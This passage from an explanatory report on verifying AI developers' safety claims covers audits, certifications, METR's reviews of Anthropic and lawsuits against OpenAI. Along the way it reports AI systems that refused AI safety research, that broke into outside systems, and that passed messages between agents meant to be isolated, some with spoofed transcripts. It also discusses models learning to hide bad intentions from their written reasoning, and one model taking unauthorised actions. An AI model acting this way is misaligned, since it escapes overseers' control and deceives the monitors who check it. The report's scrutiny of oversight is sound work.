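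OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of its models more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both figures count the same kind of event, a reader of the company's publications would have known about roughly a third of them. Even the higher number may be incomplete, because the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of every incident it knew about. It had answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

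This changes how to interpret OpenAI's top score from Wang and colleagues. They reviewed pre-2025 material, so they could not have known about any of this. But their method would not have exposed it later either, because it credits a company for saying that it tests its models securely until someone obtains contrary evidence.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Anthropic's and Meta's models also broke into real systems, which supports his point, but other companies' failures don't affect whether OpenAI's assurances were true. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

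The state brought its case under older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, and the complaint's title page does not cite SB 53. The unfair competition law may suit the facts better, since it covers misleading statements whether or not anyone was injured. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, so the fine for 400 violations by one defendant would equal SB 53's $1 million maximum for a single violation. If the court counted each misled customer as a violation, as the government counted page views in the Facebook case, the total could be very large.

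California does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53 or AB 2013, and the EU does not appear to have fined a developer under its rules for general-purpose models. The first state lawsuit over an AI developer's safety assurances instead relies on allegedly false statements to the public, as the FTC's cases against Google and Facebook did. The FTC's investigation of AI developers may lead to more such cases.

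### Attempts to override state law

The state laws may not last in their present form. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws and dropped it. A similar proposal for that year's defence bill also failed, after 36 state attorneys general opposed it (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states whose laws the administration considers onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect the following month.

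In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. The effect on verification would be mixed, because California and New York would lose control of rules they had just written, but the largest developers would face compulsory audits that neither state had managed to impose.

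A Senate draft that went further would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and also override state laws, as Stan (2026) reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled. When California sued OpenAI in November, Congress still had not passed a comprehensive AI bill, although both OpenAI and Anthropic supported one.

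## Certificates and outside reviewers inside AI companies

Lawmakers in California and New York dropped outside auditors from their AI safety laws, so a business that wants independent evidence about a developer mostly has to rely on what the developer offers, usually a SOC 2 report and sometimes an ISO 42001 certificate. Outside firms issue both, but neither normally shows whether the developer trains on its customers' data. A few reviewers have begun to work inside AI companies and can ask more pointed questions, but so far only on terms the companies set.

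### What the certificates cover

The accountancy profession's criteria for a SOC 2 attestation cover five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory. The company decides whether to add the others, describes its own system, and picks the controls that are meant to satisfy the criteria. In a Type 1 report, the accounting firm judges whether the controls are well designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, it also tests whether they worked over a period, typically three months to a year.

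This improves on the Google assessment of 2012, because the company no longer writes the criteria. But the report covers a no-training promise only if the company includes it. The privacy criteria come closest to covering the promise, since they limit a company to its stated uses of personal information, but a draft contract or source code may contain none. The company must also list its main commitments to customers in its description of the system. A developer could list the no-training promise there and have the firm test the controls that keep business customers' chats out of training datasets. Customers can check the report to see whether the developer did this, but they usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement first.

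ISO 42001 is an international standard, published in 2023, for how an organisation manages AI. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. To be certified, a company must adopt an AI policy, assess risks, assign responsibilities and keep improving. An annex lists 38 controls, some of which concern the origin and quality of data, and the company may omit any of them if it can justify doing so. A certification body hired by the company examines these arrangements, returns every year, and issues a new certificate every three years. The certificate is good evidence that a developer has a procedure for recording where its data comes from, but very weak evidence that a given dataset contains no customer chats, because certification does not require anyone to search the dataset.

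Many customers check only whether a supplier has a certificate. Clarence Chio, chief executive of Coverbase, describes purchasing departments that demand a SOC 2 report and move on once they have it.

### The allegations against Delve

That habit is risky if the report is unsound. Delve, a start-up that had raised $32 million, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar reviews. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower, DeepDelver, accused it in *Delve* (2026) of producing fake evidence and writing conclusions that audit firms simply approved. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises allegations that some conclusions existed before the period under examination had ended, and that some reports rated controls as effective without evidence of access reviews, logging or incident-response tests. If the allegations are true,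 hundreds of companies may be relying on attestations with no real testing behind them.

In *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denies the accusations. The company says it only provides software that helps customers meet the requirements, and that it neither conducts audits nor issues reports. According to IANS Research, Delve also says that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. The accusations warrant caution because DeepDelver is anonymous and relied partly on leaked data.

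Even in Delve's version, where a software company supplies the templates and a separate auditor signs the opinion, customers need to know how much the auditor tested, and the finished report may not make that clear. An auditor who copied a template and one who spent weeks taking samples could produce nearly identical documents. Large AI developers can afford established firms, which makes forged evidence less likely, but a customer relying on the report still needs to read the section on tests and results.

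### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

The nonprofit evaluator METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that the danger from its models is acceptably low. These reviews address questions much closer to those a sceptical outsider would ask. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is a good example because it documents the whole process.

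In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research, because the model could not do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic treated the model's performance in AI research, the field the company understood best, as an early sign of what the model could do in other sciences.

The review began on 6 March, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a confidential supplement. The supplement included an internal review of the report, the questions from a staff survey, and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic and METR discussed the material in a shared Slack channel. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and its finished review on 27 April.

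Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy to show the model's limits, so its case rested mainly on the survey, which sixteen employees had answered. The report stated that none of them believed the model met the threshold, but five had originally answered differently. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) explains that three thought it likely that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools, and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

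METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, which a reader could not have discovered from the public report. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

The survey had other faults. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so fifteen people who each saw a 40% chance would have produced the same reassuring result as fifteen who saw almost none. In the survey, Anthropic told staff that their answers were one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The most important table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which may have put pressure on them, although METR had no particular reason to think it did.

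METR also found a gap in the argument. Ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the danger, because a model that can't completely replace a researcher could still run and analyse all the experiments while people chose the direction. This might accelerate AI progress enormously.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, but it judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. It relied instead on its own tests of the model and on the months in which the public had used Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous science. The public versions of PwC's reports on Google and Facebook contain no comparable criticism of the companies' evidence.

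Anthropic had the right to redact the review and could have stopped its publication because the process was still a pilot, but it did neither. METR published two versions in May. One reviewed the report as METR had received it, and the other took account of corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. The complaint about the missing answer counts as a significant issue only in the first version, which METR recommends reading. If METR had published only the second, the public would have seen a better report and never learned that METR had found a miscounted survey.

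### How a reviewer can test the company's answers

METR still depended on Anthropic to describe the survey and the follow-up conversations honestly. It had tried to reduce this dependence in its first review, which concerned the risk that a model might deliberately sabotage the company's work. That review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), describes a list of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability. Others concerned the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. METR wanted to know whether training had put pressure on that reasoning, because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down.

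Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. An assessor who accepted the first answer would have certified a mistake that the company did not know it had made.

METR's list resembles a management assertion, but the reviewer wrote it. This keeps the company from leaving out an awkward subject, which was the main weakness of the assessments of Google. METR could not publish the company's answers and had only limited means of verifying them. It asked to interview employees who had not seen their employer's replies. Anthropic called for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but by the time of publication METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's.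 METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into its newer models.

Anthropic saw drafts of this review too, and many of METR's criticisms led to changes in the risk report. An earlier draft contained six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version contained three significant issues and nine minor ones. The report improved, but readers learned only how many issues the earlier draft had, not what they were.

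### Evaluators with desks at the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had started. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

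METR had already spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face, and it published its findings on 26 August. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 AI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 of the agents took part in the attack. It also reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. A reviewer with access to the records therefore still has to check whether they are genuine.

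METR studied the harder question of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October. They held some fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, although it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

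The public can read this conclusion but not most of the reasons for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and to disclose that redactions had been made and whether they mattered. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

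| What METR reviewed | What it saw | Time | What happened to METR's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report, 2025 | Unredacted report, an internal critique, written answers, one formal interview | About ten weeks | Anthropic checked it and changed nothing |
| Sabotage report, early 2026 | Five passages hidden from the public, an internal critique, answers to more than two dozen questions | Three weeks | Anthropic could veto it; METR reworded one minor point |
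| Automated research, early 2026 | Confidential supplement, survey questions, correspondence | Seven weeks | Anthropic could veto it but changed nothing |
| Speed of research, autumn 2026 | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Eleven weeks | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

METR's access has grown, and the review for which it had the most access was also the most heavily redacted. This is partly unavoidable, because a reviewer who sees more secrets has more to leave out. But readers increasingly have to trust METR's judgement, because they can't follow its reasoning from the evidence.

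Two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show why the reviewer's access still helps. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence was defensible but misleading, and only someone with both versions could correct the impression it left.

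In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Even at Anthropic, outside reviewers do not yet routinely get close access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms and relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto that review too, though it made no redactions.

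### Testing a model before its release

Pre-release testing measures what a model can do, so it requires less access to the company. In June 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5. METR used the model through an API, which lets outside software send it requests, and received a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. Given 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend and Anthropic's additional evidence supported that conclusion.

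The UK AI Security Institute does similar work as part of the government. In 2024 it and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, looking at biology, hacking, software development and the model's safeguards. They gave Anthropic their findings before the launch and published a joint report, in which they called the results preliminary because they had limited time and resources. Although developers don't fund the institute, it needs their consent to test their models, because no British law requires a company to provide access.

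The institute itself disclosed Mythos 5's unauthorised actions, but the public learns of other findings through the developer. For instance, Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 mentioned that earlier models had often refused to help with AI safety research when the institute tested them.

METR's 38 tasks and the institute's tests cannot show whether a developer follows its own safety procedures, because a company could skip a required internal review and still give testers a model that behaves well.

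### Compliance reviews and graded audits

Homewood and colleagues' *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes to address that gap by having an outside party determine whether a company is following its safety framework. Homewood and colleagues distinguish this from an adequacy review, which evaluates whether the framework is good enough. A company could pass the compliance review with a very weak framework, just as Google could satisfy its own checklist. But separating the two lets a reviewer use records to settle whether a required test took place, without first resolving disagreements about how dangerous the model is.

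By the time of the paper, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews. Homewood and colleagues discuss who should carry them out, which records and staff the reviewer should have access to, how much to publish, and how a breach should affect a model's development or release. For each question, they describe a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option. They accept that reviews cost money, create security risks and can damage a company's reputation, but think that practices from other industries can reduce these problems.

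Brundage and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for auditors to check developers' claims about safety and security and also to judge their practices against outside standards. It covers whole organisations as well as single models, and it discusses the risks of having the audited company pay the auditor. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent audits of AI companies.

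Its most useful idea is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels that would show how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, auditors examine a system with limited time and access, much as outside evaluators already do. At levels 2 and 3, auditors get progressively deeper access to internal records and staff, so they rely less on the company's own statements. Level 4 would require continuous verification that could withstand a company's attempts to deceive the auditor and was strong enough to support a treaty between governments.

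A published level would have helped readers of PwC's assessments judge how much testing they were based on. METR's review of the survey would probably rank near the bottom of the scale, because it depended on what Anthropic chose to share. Work by evaluators with internal tools could rank higher. Level 4 is not yet achievable because it would probably require something like the hardware monitoring that researchers have so far only designed.

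### Licensed private verifiers

Some legislators want to create a market for this work. California's Senate Bill 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers. An early version would have given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over harm their models caused. Supporters hoped that specialist organisations could hire experts and update their standards faster than a government agency.

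The legal defence would give developers a strong reason to take part, but it would also revive the dispute over LifeLock. Because a certificate would block a lawsuit, developers would look for the verifier most likely to grant one. If several verifiers competed for a few wealthy clients, the strictest could go out of business. The state could withdraw licences from lenient verifiers, but officials would need the expertise to recognise a lenient review, and their lack of it is one of the arguments for using private verifiers. Developers would gain less from choosing a lenient verifier if a certificate served as evidence in court but did not decide the case, which is how the FTC's majority treated LifeLock's.

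### Independence, staff and secrecy

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too little independence and too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. SE Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would generally have a conflict of interest.

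METR's published disagreements are a partial answer. So is its refusal to take payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment, since the FTC's assessors all depended on fees. But METR acknowledges that AI companies give it access and free use of their models, which it needs for much of its research, so it still depends on them. Anthropic has also recruited other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture has a more conventional conflict of interest than friendship, because it also has a large business helping clients adopt Claude.

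The objection that outside reviewers lack authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave. Meta's assessor can rely on an FTC order, whereas METR's rights come from agreements with the companies. If METR found a serious breach and Anthropic disputed the finding, no regulator would automatically receive the full report.

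Such a regulator would also ease the conflict over secrecy. Anthropic has a fair reason to hide how it speeds up its research, since publishing the methods could help competitors do the same. Under the FTC orders, the public got redacted reports, but officials could read the full versions. The same arrangement for METR's assessments would let someone outside Anthropic and METR check whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusion.

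For the largest developers, finding qualified people is a bigger obstacle than money. A leading AI company could easily afford X's costs under its FTC order, though a start-up might struggle. People who know how to test the strongest models can usually earn more by building them, and strict rules against personal ties would exclude many of the rest. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests would let a second team check the first team's work, so fewer people would need to spend months inside each company.

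Outside reviews can also reassure people about things that nobody reviewed. In May 2026, readers learned that METR agreed with Anthropic about the risk from automated research. METR stated in a footnote that it had not examined the same report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. For eleven months, until that April, Anthropic had left its filters against biological-weapons requests off for 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The company disclosed the failure itself in August. A reviewer who read only those two sections would probably have missed it too. They would have had to send test requests through every route people used to reach the models, including the contractors', to find it.
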